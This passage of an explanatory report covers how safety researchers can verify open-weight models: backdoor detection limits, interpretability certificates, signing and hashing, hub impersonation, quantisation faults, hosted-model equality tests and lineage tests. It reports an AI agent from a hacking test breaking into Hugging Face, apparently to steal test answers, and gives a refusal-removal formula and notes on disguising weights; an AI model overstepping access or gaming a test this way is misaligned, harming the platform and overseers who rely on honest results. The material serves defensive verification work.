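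The 2024 paper adapts this to models in which an attacker has deliberately corrupted the answers to chosen inputs. The defender only needs to query the model, and unlike in the game above, the attacker can choose which input to target. But the proofs have strict conditions:

- The model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check on a random sample.
- The defender must know how the inputs are distributed. In the main theorems, all inputs are equally likely.
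- The correct answers must follow a fairly simple pattern. They must be close to a linear or polynomial function, or to a function made up of a few large components, such as a shallow decision tree.

Even in the linear case, the basic method can magnify errors. For inputs of 1,000 numbers, it guarantees an answer within 1 of the ideal only if the model is within 1/20,000 of the correct answer on most inputs. A second method magnifies errors less if the errors in the real data are not malicious.

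There is no reason to think good answers to open-ended questions follow such a simple pattern, so these theorems don't provide a way to clean a chatbot. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe them as preliminary evidence that the approach might one day work on real models. Even then, the method that cleans a whole model would create the same problem for safety researchers as retraining does. It produces a replacement that is essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor, so the original's other peculiarities would disappear too.

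### Can anyone certify what a feature means?

Because behavioural tests can't rule out every backdoor, researchers need to know whether they can trust what they read from a model's internals. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) use the term "interpretable replacement networks" for simpler networks that stand in for part of a model so that people can read its features. Examples include SAEs and transcoders, which imitate the computation of one component of a layer.

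Ladner and Althoff reworded sentences and checked whether the 20 most active features stayed the same. They measured the overlap in the same way as the TrojAI team had in its SAE test, from 0 for no shared features to 1 for identical sets. An overlap of 0.54 means that about 14 of the 20 features stayed, and 0.13 means that about five did. These are some of the averages across layers:

| Model | Replacement network | After replacing one word with a synonym | After rephrasing the whole sentence |
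|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.49 | 0.20 |

In one example, a request about growing a pathogen activated features related to pathogens, but after a synonym swap the main features were about workplace culture. An auditor relying on those features would have let the request through.

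Testing more paraphrases can reveal worse cases but can't prove that none exist. Ladner and Althoff therefore used formal verification, which calculates a guaranteed limit for a whole region of possible internal activity at once. They built each region around a sentence and its reworded versions. A replacement network is δ-equivalent to the part of the model it imitates if

|model's value − replacement's value| ≤ δ

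for every number in the output and every point in the region. If δ is small, the replacement is faithful throughout the region. The software can also calculate how many of the original top features are certain to remain. An auditor would need both results to certify an interpretation, because a replacement that always showed the same harmless features would be stable but useless.

For GPT-2's SAE, the certified gap at layer 1 was below 1, but rewording a sentence could change the model's own activity by about as much. In later layers, the gap grew so large that Ladner and Althoff doubt the features are still meaningful. Retraining the layer-6 SAE to make it easier to verify reduced the certified gap by about 90%. Even then, they could guarantee only that two or three of the top 20 features would remain.

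The SAE may not be the only cause of this. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases, so some features probably changed because the model's computation changed.

These certificates apply to one layer at a time, because the verification software can't yet follow a region through a whole language model. They also cover only inputs similar to the researcher's starting sentence. An input containing an unknown trigger would probably fall outside that region, so a backdoored model could receive the same certificate as a clean one.

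## How can a researcher confirm which model files were studied?

Every scan, certificate or experiment applies to one particular set of weights, so researchers need to know which set they have. Checking this is much easier than showing that a model has no backdoor. The tools software companies use to confirm that a downloaded file is the one its publisher released also work for models. But they don't cover everything that affects how a model behaves, and they can't be used on a model that runs on someone else's computers.

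### Hashes, revisions and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and there is no known practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If two teams get the same hash, they have the same file. But the hash doesn't show who made the file. An intruder who can replace a model on a website can probably also replace a hash printed next to it, so the hash should come from somewhere else, such as a published paper.

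Hugging Face stores each model as a Git repository, which keeps past versions of its files. Each version, or revision, has an identifier that Git computes from the contents. A script that loads a model by name alone gets the latest revision. Specifying an identifier, which programmers call pinning, takes one extra argument in the code, and the script then gets that exact revision or an error. If a paper gives only the model's name, readers have to guess which revision it used. Pinning can't recover a repository that its owner has deleted.

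A digital signature connects the files to a person or organisation, and anyone can check it with the signer's public key.

### Signing a checkpoint

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing models in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works. Suppose a developer releases a model as four weight files, a configuration file and a tokenizer:

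1. The developer's signing program hashes each of the six files and lists the results in a manifest.
2. It signs the whole manifest and saves the signature in a separate file, so the model files stay as they were.
3. The user's program hashes the downloaded files again, compares the results with the manifest and checks the signature.

Because the manifest covers all six files, swapping the tokenizer makes the check fail just as altering the weights does.

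The developer can sign with its own long-term key or with Sigstore, a free signing service. To use Sigstore, the developer logs in with an existing account, such as a company email account. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that ties a temporary key to that account, and records the signature in a public log. The developer can search this log for signatures that someone else made in its name.

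To check a model signed this way, the user supplies the files and the signature, and specifies the signer's expected identity and the company that vouches for it, as the example commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. The expected identity is the easiest part to get wrong. Someone could open an account with a name like "Qwen-official" and sign an altered model with it, and the signature would be valid for that account. The user has to find out which account Alibaba uses to sign its models from a source the impostor doesn't control.

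There is little public evidence about how many developers sign their models. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the signing format, names NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle as hubs adopting it. Nobody seems to have published a count for Hugging Face, so researchers should assume a download from there is unsigned unless they find a signature.

A valid signature proves that the files are the ones the signer signed. It would be just as valid if an employee had secretly fine-tuned the weights the day before signing. It also doesn't show how the developer trained the model. Maruseac and colleagues say the format may later include information about training data. A draft that Sharif submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, proposes separate signed records for the training documents, the weights, each compressed copy and each hosted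 deployment. But a signed list of training documents would prove only that the developer had made the list, and checking whether it is true would take other methods.

### What goes wrong on model hubs

A model's name on Hugging Face does not reliably identify its files. When someone deletes an account, anyone else can register the same account name, according to *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a report from the security company Palo Alto Networks. The new owner can then upload a different model under the old model's full name. Users may not notice the change if the original owner moved the model to another account before deleting the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old model name to the new one, so old scripts keep working, but the redirect stops when someone registers the old account name again.

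Saraf and Balassiano found abandoned names in the model catalogues of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. They registered one from each, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their server, and gained access to the machines that ran it. Google now scans its catalogue for such models every day. The team also found thousands of public code repositories that refer to names anyone could claim.

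A team that runs the code from a three-year-old paper might download a stranger's model, get a different result and conclude that the original finding was wrong. Pinning the revision in the script prevents this, because the stranger's repository would not contain that revision.

A hash or pinned revision doesn't help someone who starts with the wrong repository. CSO Online's *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads* (May 2026) reported on a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter. Its description was almost identical to the original's, but its loader.py file installed software that stole passwords from Windows computers.

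The file format determines whether loading a model can run hidden code. Older PyTorch checkpoints use pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions to run when the file opens. The newer safetensors format is a better choice because it holds only the numbers and basic information about them, so it cannot execute code by design, as Hive Security notes. But it would not have protected anyone who ran the fake model's loader.py, a separate program, and it does not prevent backdoors in the weights, which are ordinary numbers in either format.

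### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, raising the possibility that it had altered models at the source. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. According to a later timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agent came from an OpenAI test of hacking ability and was apparently trying to steal the answers. It took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, and the only customer content it reached was five datasets that seemed connected to the test.

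The agent also gained permission to change some of Hugging Face's source code. Altered software could have affected people who used a model even if the model's files were intact. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes, and its published packages matched their expected hashes. But noze notes that this was Hugging Face's own report and that no independent investigation had confirmed it. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds that such findings cover only the records the company examined.

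The public models were therefore very probably unaffected. A researcher who had recorded a model's hash before 9 July could confirm this for that model without relying on Hugging Face.

### Copies with the refusals removed

"Abliterated" models, which have had their refusals removed, are harder to confirm. The original developer's signature no longer matches because the weights have changed. A hash shows only that a team has the same altered copy as everybody else, so the team has to trust whoever made that copy as well as the original developer.

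It is safer to verify the original model and then remove the refusals oneself. A common method finds a direction r in the model's internal activity that is associated with refusal, scaled to length 1. It then changes every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream into

W′ = W − r(rᵀW),

so that the matrix can no longer add anything in that direction.

A researcher can also use the formula to check someone else's copy. If the uploader publishes r, the researcher can apply the formula to the original weights and compare the result with the download. Without r, the researcher can subtract each original matrix from its altered version. Apart from rounding, every column of the difference should be a multiple of the same vector r, and r should be the same for every matrix that uses that direction. If the copy passes this check, the uploader can't have made arbitrary other changes to those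 matrices. The remaining weights should be identical to the original.

Many copies would fail for innocent reasons, such as the uploader removing several directions or fine-tuning the model afterwards to repair damage. A researcher can see these extra changes but can't easily tell whether they include a backdoor. If the uploader doesn't say which model the copy came from, the researcher has to identify it by testing before making any comparison.

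### Why the same weights can behave differently

People who run models on their own computers often use quantised copies to save memory. At 3 bits per weight, for example, each weight in a small block takes one of eight values. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) shows why a hash isn't enough. It tested 305 such files from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. All were general or specialised models that can write code.

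Seven of the files solved at most six of 164 programming problems, although less compressed versions of the same models worked. The broken files wrote text at normal speed, without crashing or producing an error message. All seven were heavily compressed versions of models with at most 4 billion parameters. Patodiya rebuilt five of them from the developers' original weights, and the numbers matched exactly, so the compression recipe, rather than file corruption, had broken the models.

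Three of the broken files were versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. Patodiya fixed them by running sample text through the model to find which weights mattered most, then rounding those more carefully. Their scores rose from zero to between 76 and 113 out of 164 problems, at the same level of compression.

A broken copy of a model could easily mislead a safety study. A model that produces nonsense never gives usable instructions for making a weapon, so an automatic test might score it as very safe. Asking it a few ordinary questions first would reveal the problem. Quantising a model, which compresses its weights, can also activate a backdoor designed to stay dormant until then, so a clean result for the original weights doesn't necessarily apply to a quantised copy.

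Matching hashes prove that two of these files are the same, but files with different hashes can still contain identical weights, stored in a different order or with different labels. Patodiya overlooked this in a first comparison, which reported every rebuilt file as different from the official one.

The tokenizer can also change a model's behaviour. Of the 305 files, 26 lacked the information about how to split text before tokenizing it, so Ollama used a generic rule. For a small DeepSeek coding model, this changed 6% to 8% of the tokens in the prompts. Even the uncompressed version solved only 16 of the 164 problems, or about 10%. Its developers had reported 65.2%, but on an easier version of the test and with their own prompt. But 14 other files that lacked the same information worked well, so Patodiya doesn't blame the tokenizer alone.

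Chat models also have a chat template, a file or setting that adds the markers around each message. A signature can cover the template, but the software that runs the model may use its own template instead.

That software can also change the model's answers through rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Inference programs perform billions of additions in different orders, so their results differ slightly. When two next tokens are almost equally likely, such a difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may change too.

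Researchers can manage these differences by recording what they used. When Patodiya repeated 225 answers on another computer with the same type of graphics card and the same version of Ollama, every answer matched character for character.

### Models that run on somebody else's computers

Many researchers lack the hardware to run the largest open-weight models, so they pay a hosting company to run them. These researchers then have no files to hash. The host might compress the model to save money, use the wrong template or run a different model.

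Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical check for this. The researcher sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several answers from each, and calculates

D = (average similarity within the trusted answers) + (average similarity within the host's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two).

The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same character. If the trusted copy always answered "cat" and the host always answered "car", D would be 3 + 3 − (2 × 2) = 2. If both always answered "cat", D would be 3 + 3 − (2 × 3) = 0. Real answers vary, so the researcher also calculates how large D tends to be when both sets come from the same model, and reports a difference only if the host's D is larger than chance would explain.

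In simulations with about 10 answers per prompt, the test typically detected compression or watermarking 77% of the time. It also detected fine-tuning in most cases, even for a model fine-tuned on code and tested on Wikipedia passages.

The team then tested 31 hosted versions of four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Perplexity's versions failed every test, and its smallest Llama was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI's versions all passed. Liang co-founded that company, but the team says it didn't share the research with any of the companies before publishing. These results are too old to show how these companies perform now.

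More recent measurements suggest that the problem has not gone away. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number from 1 to 100, in four languages. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own habits. Qwen3-Max, for example, answered 42 every time to one such question in English. Bruckner measured how much two sets of answers differed on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap:

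| Comparison | Distance |
|---|---|
| Two halves of the same model's answers (median) | 0.140 |
| The same model at two hosts (median) | 0.227 |
| GPT-4 at Microsoft and at OpenAI | 0.392 |
| Two different models (median) | 0.463 |
| Llama 3.2 3B at Cloudflare and at Parasail | 0.716 |

The 0.140 is mostly chance, because each half contained few answers to each question. Hosts usually made only a modest difference beyond that, but for 10 of the 34 pairs of hosts, the distance was greater than that between the most similar 5% of different models. The two versions of Llama 3.2 3B differed far more than two unrelated models typically do. Bruckner notes that such differences can have innocent causes, such as compression or an update that reached only one host. Whatever the cause, a refusal rate that a safety study measures at one of these hosts might not hold at the other.

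How easily compression can be detected depends on the model and the test. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) applied a simple text classifier to answers published by Gao and colleagues. The classifier distinguished compressed from uncompressed versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model almost perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.99, but did no better than guessing with an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

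A host that substitutes another model only some of the time is also hard to catch. If a share s of the answers comes from the substitute, the expected value of D is s² times what it would be if all of them did. Substituting 10% of the answers therefore reduces the expected value of D to 1% of its full size. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses this by also estimating the share of requests that a service has sent to another model.

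None of these tests can rule out a backdoor. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, warns that passing an equality test doesn't certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the answers examined. If a host ran a backdoored version of the model and the prompts never included the trigger, D would be close to zero.

A host could instead provide cryptographic evidence of which model it ran. Gao and colleagues report that an early method took 41 minutes to prove a single answer from a small image model. Newer systems are designed to need much less computation. One of them, *IMMACULATE* (2026), builds its checks into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and its experiments include replacing a 70-billion-parameter Llama with the 8-billion-parameter version. Such systems work only if the host agrees to use them, whereas a researcher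 can run an equality test without the host's permission.

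## Can a checkpoint's ancestry be read from its weights or outputs?

Any further training changes a model's hash, so hashes can't show whether one model came from another. Safety researchers sometimes need to know this, for example when a team finds a behaviour in Qwen, wants to repeat the experiment on an unrelated model, and has to be sure that the second model isn't a modified Qwen.

To find a model's parent, most teams would look at its Hugging Face page, where the uploader can name one. But the field is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a 2025 count by Horwitz and colleagues in which more than 60% of the site's models had no documented parent.

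Developers also dispute where models came from. In July 2025, an anonymous group published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which Huawei denied. The group measured how spread out the attention weights were in each layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. That is less conclusive than it sounds, because a similarity score has to be compared with those of unrelated models, which typically fall between 0.3 and 0.7 on this measure.

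### A lineage test as a hypothesis test

A lineage test starts by assuming that two models are unrelated (the null hypothesis). The tester calculates their similarity score and the p-value, which is the probability that unrelated models would score at least as high. A tester who reports a relationship whenever the p-value is below 1% will wrongly match about 1% of unrelated pairs. To find out how often the test misses real relationships, the tester has to try it on models whose parents are known.

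Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, call two models independent if their training started from separately chosen random weights. Two models can meet this definition even if their developers used the same data or trained one on the other's outputs.

Their method gets a p-value without needing a collection of unrelated models. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, which can be reordered along with their weights without changing the function the model computes. The starting weights are random and ordinary training treats all units alike, so every order was equally likely. If models A and B are independent, a shuffled copy of A should resemble B as much as A does. If A is a fine-tuned version of B, each unit in A still resembles the unit in the same position in B, and shuffling destroys that match. If A resembles B more than any of 99 shuffled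 copies does, the p-value is 1 in 100.

A faster version pairs each unit in A with the most similar unit in B, then checks whether the paired units occupy the same positions. On 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture, it found all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens since Llama 2.

The team also trained two OLMo models on the same data, but with different starting weights and data order. They ran four tests at each of four points in training, and sharing data did not make the models look related. The smallest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is unremarkable among so many.

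Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could shuffle its units after fine-tuning. To counter this, Zhu and colleagues match the two models' units twice, using two different signals from each layer, and check whether the two matchings agree. Shuffling changes both matchings in the same way, so they still agree if the models are related. This version has no proven error rate, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs looked like valid p-values. It also works on models of different sizes, and it traced the layers of Llama 3.2-3B to the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta made them from.

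### Following one formula through

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, use a score that is unaffected by shuffling. In each layer they study, one matrix, W_in, reads from the residual stream, and another, W_out, writes back to it. They calculate

M = W_out W_in,

R = M − (tr(M)/d) I,

where d is the number of rows in M, tr(M) is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They then compare the two models layer by layer:

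score = average of (R_A · R_B) / (|R_A| |R_B|).

The dot again means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results, and |R| is the square root of the sum of the squares of R's numbers. A score of 1 means that the matrices have the same pattern, and 0 means that their patterns are unrelated.

The subtraction is there because training tends to give M a large component along the identity matrix, whatever the model's ancestry. In this invented example with d = 2, the diagonal of each M adds up to 8, so the method subtracts 4 from both diagonal numbers:

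| Model | Rows of M | Rows of R | Similarity to A using M | Similarity to A using R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the reference | (5, 2), (0, 3) | (1, 2), (0, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| B, fine-tuned from A | (5, 2), (1, 3) | (1, 2), (1, −1) | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| C, trained independently | (5, −1), (1, 3) | (1, −1), (1, −1) | 0.87 | 0 |

Without the subtraction, C looks closely related to A. The example exaggerates the problem. Among Thakur and Khoury's small GPT-2-style models, independent ones had an average similarity of only 0.027 before the subtraction and 0.0015 after it.

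Shuffling the units replaces W_in with P W_in and W_out with W_out Pᵀ, where P is a permutation matrix. The product M = W_out W_in stays the same because PᵀP is the identity matrix. M also stays the same when some units' incoming weights are multiplied by a factor and their outgoing weights are divided by it. Thakur and Khoury disguised models in both ways, and the score still separated related from unrelated models perfectly.

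It also survived ordinary changes such as fine-tuning, quantisation and pruning (setting some weights to zero). In a test on 45 pairs of models with about 30 million parameters, the lowest score for a related pair was 0.855, for a copy with 70% of its weights set to zero, while no unrelated pair scored above 0.004.

Thakur and Khoury then compared Llama 2 7B with ten public models of similar design. Meta's chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna, another fine-tuned version, scored 0.996. CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. None of the seven independently trained models scored above 0.0004.

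The method reports a match if a model scores higher than every unrelated model in the comparison set. With n unrelated models, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/(n + 1), so with seven it is at least 12.5%. The gap between 0.0004 and 0.336 is much stronger evidence than a p-value of 12.5%, but estimating a precise error rate would require more independently trained models, and few developers have trained one with exactly this architecture.

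A low score is less trustworthy if someone had a reason to hide the relationship. In a test on small networks that were not language models, Thakur and Khoury adjusted a copy's weights to lower its score. They reduced it to the level of an unrelated model while increasing the network's error by only 1.5%.

### Quick scans, merges and the direction of descent

Comparing complete models is slow when there are many possible parents. Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA reads 100 to 300 MB of a 7-billion-parameter model, instead of about 15 GB, and takes about two minutes without a graphics card. The layer number and the matrix's role determine which weights it reads, so it compares the same positions in every model of the same shape. It combines four measures of similarity into a probability and reports a match if that probability is at least 0.90.

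modelDNA picked the right parent for all 13 models in a test where developers had documented the parent. It was also tested on 107 incorrect pairings, and none scored above 0.66. Even if those pairings were independent, zero false matches in 107 would be compatible with a false-match rate of up to 2.8%, and they were not fully independent because the same models appear in many of them.

The samples can also show how much each parent contributed to a merged model, whose weights are roughly a weighted average of its parents' weights. Monarch-7B's creator published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 for its three parents, and modelDNA estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But the user has to supply the list of possible parents, and the estimates can be misleading if the list omits a parent.

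These similarity scores are the same whichever model comes first, so they can't show which is the parent. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a third model from the same family, called the witness. When comparing models A and B, A's score is the cosine of the angle between the directions from A's weights to B's and from A's weights to the witness's. B's score uses the directions from B's weights to A's and to the witness's. The model with the lower score is probably the parent.

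Suppose each model had only two weights, with the parent at (0, 0), its child at (1, 0) and another child, the witness, at (0, 1). From the parent, the directions to the two children are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. From the first child, the direction to the parent is (−1, 0) and the direction to the witness is (−1, 1), so their cosine is 0.71. A child tends to score higher because both directions lead back towards the parent. The rule can fail if the two children changed in similar ways, or if the witness changed much more than the other child.

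With one witness, the method identified the parent correctly in 95.3% of decisions, and averaging over all available witnesses raised this to 99.4%. Distinguishing a parent-child pair from a pair of siblings was harder, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%. However, the researchers took the correct answers mainly from Hugging Face pages, whose unverified claims a lineage test is supposed to check.

| Method | Test on public models | Result | Main restriction |
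|---|---|---|---|
| Unit matching by Zhu and colleagues | 210 pairs from 21 models | Found all 69 related pairs | Shuffling defeats the version with exact p-values |
| Residual scores by Thakur and Khoury | 10 models compared with Llama 2 7B | Separated 3 related from 7 unrelated | Needs models with the same depth and width |
| modelDNA by Bin Adil and Aamir | 13 true and 107 wrong pairings | No errors | Finds no match if the number of layers has changed |
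| Witness Overlap by Li and colleagues | 176 models in 16 families | 95.3% of directions right with one witness | Needs a known family and a third member |

The perfect results come from small tests in which nobody had tried hard to hide a relationship. They are good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning leaves a model's ancestry visible in its weights.

### Tests that use only a model's answers

When a company provides a model only through its servers, outsiders have to infer its ancestry from its outputs. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares a target model with a pool of possible ancestors. In one version, every model predicts the next token of each of 100,000 unfinished sentences, and the method measures how often each candidate disagrees with the target.

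The test's null hypothesis is that all the candidates are equally close to the target. The test repeatedly shuffles the results among the candidates, sentence by sentence, to measure how far the closest one would stand out by chance. If the closest candidate stands out more than that, it goes on a list of probable ancestors, and the test is run again on the rest until no remaining candidate stands out.

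At the 95% setting, the method guarantees that, as the number of prompts grows, the list will include every true ancestor in the pool with a probability of at least 95%. The guarantee does not limit how often the list includes models that are not ancestors, so a list of every candidate would satisfy it. To show that the list will contain only true ancestors, Qiu and colleagues have to assume that every true ancestor is closer to the target than any unrelated model is.

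The method was tested on 455 models with up to 3 billion parameters. When a pool of 50 candidates held two true ancestors, its list included both in 96% of cases and contained 2.1 models on average. Testing the pool as a whole also avoids the build-up of false matches that comes from checking candidates one at a time. If each check had a 1% false-match rate and the checks were independent, a model with no ancestor among 50 candidates would get at least one false match about 39% of the time.

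But rejecting this null hypothesis doesn't prove descent. A candidate could stand out because it is a sibling of the target or because its developer used similar data. Qiu and colleagues drew the unrelated candidates at random and attribute some errors in larger pools to models from the true ancestor's family.

In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) look for distinctive mistakes. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, they select 40 that the source model answers wrongly and confidently, choosing the same answer even when the options are reordered. They prefer questions where an unrelated model does not give the same wrong answer. They then ask the suspect model these 40 questions and count how often it makes the same mistakes.

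In one comparison, the assistant version of Qwen2.5-7B matched the base model's answer on 39 of 40 selected questions. Qwen3-1.7B, which the team treats as unrelated, matched on 10, the average for random guessing among four options. The difference was much smaller on randomly chosen questions, where the assistant version matched on 32 and Qwen3-1.7B on 21.

The full test covered 770 pairs from 56 public models. With the threshold set to allow false matches in 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma detected 87.8% of related ones. It needs only ordinary text from the suspected descendant, but it needs the source model's probabilities for each answer, which anyone can get if that model is open-weight. Changing the suspected descendant's system prompt or sampling settings did not weaken detection much. The team did not test models whose owners had tried to evade detection, for example by training them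 to answer the public question set differently.

### Shared weights or shared data?

Two models can give similar answers because one descends from the other or because they learned from the same text. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured how much each matters. They gave 32 open-weight models 250 short prompts, such as "The capital of France is", and recorded each model's 20 highest-ranked next tokens. For each pair of models, they calculated the share of tokens on both lists, then subtracted the overlap that unrelated prompts would produce.

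| Relationship | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.35 |
| One fine-tuned from the other | 3 | 0.33 |
| Same family, different size | 36 | 0.28 |
| Same developer, next generation | 30 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.17 |

Models that shared only data scored as high as models that shared weights. There were only three pairs, and all of those in the top row are Pythia models from one developer. But other models trained on the Pile, Pythia's public dataset, also resembled Pythia, even though some came from another organisation and used a different tokenizer, and some had a different kind of architecture. A high score therefore can't show that one model descends from another.

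Two Pythia models already had a resemblance score of 0.25 after 0.7% of their training, when they could answer almost none of the factual questions. It is therefore unlikely that they resembled each other only because both had learned the correct answers.

TokenPrint is better at narrowing down the possible base models than at identifying the exact one. For five DeepSeek-R1 models that DeepSeek built on Qwen or Llama, it ranked the true base model first in one case and second in the other four, out of 33 candidates. By default it uses activations from near the end of the model, which requires access to the weights, but the final outputs alone distinguished the families slightly better.

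Stemma may be better at distinguishing shared ancestry from shared training data, because its unrelated pairs include different Qwen generations, which probably share much of their training text. But Zhu and colleagues ran a controlled test with OLMo, using models with the same data and different starting weights, and Zhang and colleagues ran no such test for Stemma. Their related groups also include models distilled from another model's outputs, so a match may reflect distillation rather than shared weights.

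Researchers can compare both the weights and the outputs of open-weight models. If two models give similar answers but a weight-based test finds no relationship, they probably learned from similar data or one learned from the other's outputs, unless someone has disguised the weights.

### When the ancestor itself is the problem

A lineage test can establish that a model descends from Qwen, but not that Alibaba's description of Qwen is accurate. If the original release contained a backdoor, its descendants could inherit it and would still pass the test. Knowing the ancestry would still be useful if someone later found the backdoor, because researchers could work out which other models and studies it might affect.

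A high score also doesn't rule out further undisclosed training. Llama 2's chat version scored 0.995 against the base model even though Meta had trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A short secret fine-tune would probably lower the score even less.

Researchers who want to repeat a study on an independent model need to check its training data as well as its weights. The two OLMo models counted as independent, but they shared a dataset, so both would have been trained on any poisoned documents or test questions in it. A weight-based test can help rule out a backdoor inherited from a common ancestor, but not one that both models learned from the same web pages.

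Training on another model's outputs is just as hard to see in the weights. In Thakur and Khoury's experiment, models trained from scratch to imitate another model averaged a score of 0.002, compared with 0.003 for unrelated models. A weight-based test is more informative about subliminal learning, because that works mainly between models with the same starting weights.

Output tests can sometimes detect that one model was trained on another's answers. Wu and colleagues compared 13 models with DeepSeek-V3, which they treated as the teacher of the DeepSeek-R1 distilled models. One of these, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on its own model's outputs, chose the same first token as DeepSeek-V3 on 79% of the prompts, up from 69% for the Llama model it was built on. But Qwen3-14B, which was not one of the distilled models, matched DeepSeek-V3 on 86%. The increase is informative only because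 the researchers could compare the Llama model before and after distillation. If a developer mixes a rival's outputs into pretraining from the start, there is no earlier version to compare.

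## Can a developer's account of the training be verified?

A developer can make its account of the training much easier to check by publishing the data, code and intermediate checkpoints. A few projects do this, which lets outsiders answer questions about those models that they can't answer about Qwen. But someone would still have to verify that the published data produced the published weights, and there seems to be no public case of anyone doing that for a large language model.

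### What fully open projects publish

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released the Pythia models in 2023. They became one of the most widely used sets of models for studying how language models learn, according to Wiggers (2026), in *Introducing Olmicro*, which announces five small fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Much larger projects have followed Pythia:

| Family | Parameters | Training data | Also published |
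|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | 70 million to 12 billion | The dataset and the exact order in which the models saw it | Code, intermediate checkpoints |
| Marin (2025) | 8 and 32 billion | The data mix | Code, checkpoints, a running record of experiments |
| Apertus (2025) | 8 and 70 billion | Scripts that rebuild it | Code, intermediate checkpoints |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 7 and 32 billion | The tokens used in each stage, and the larger pools they came from | Code, training logs, all intermediate checkpoints |

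Marin comes from Stanford, and Apertus comes from two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model on 15 trillion tokens of openly available text. Publishing scripts, as Apertus does, is a little weaker than publishing the tokens, because someone checking the model has to rebuild the data first, and the result will match the original only if the public sources have not changed.

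A developer may also call a model "fully open" before releasing its training data. In September 2026, the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI announced K2 Horizon, a family of models with up to 375 billion parameters, and stated that every model came with its training data. But the largest model's page, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, promised to release the data, training code and intermediate checkpoints later. The technology site tbreak reported that the release would include either training data or recipes for constructing it. Researchers who need the data should check that they can download it before choosing the model.

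The testing company Artificial Analysis ranks models by openness, and Olmo 3, Apertus and MBZUAI's earlier K2-V2 share the top score of 89 out of 100. The ranking relies on what developers publish about themselves, so it measures how much they disclose, not whether those disclosures are true.

In late 2025, the best fully open models were close in performance to open-weight models of the same size. Ettinger and colleagues report that their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 78.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 70.9% for Qwen 3 32B. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, their model scored 57.5% and Qwen 3 32B scored 67.3%. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that its model outperformed Qwen2.5-72B.

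A safety researcher who insists on seeing the training data now has to study a model considerably weaker than the strongest open-weight models. In Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a November 2026 comparison of open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46 on an index of general ability and the largest K2 Horizon model scores 18. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B scores 20 with about a fourteenth of that K2 Horizon model's parameters. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which comes with much but not all of its training data, scores 14. Olmo 3, Apertus and K2-V2 have no score on the current index.

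### Tracing a behaviour to the training text

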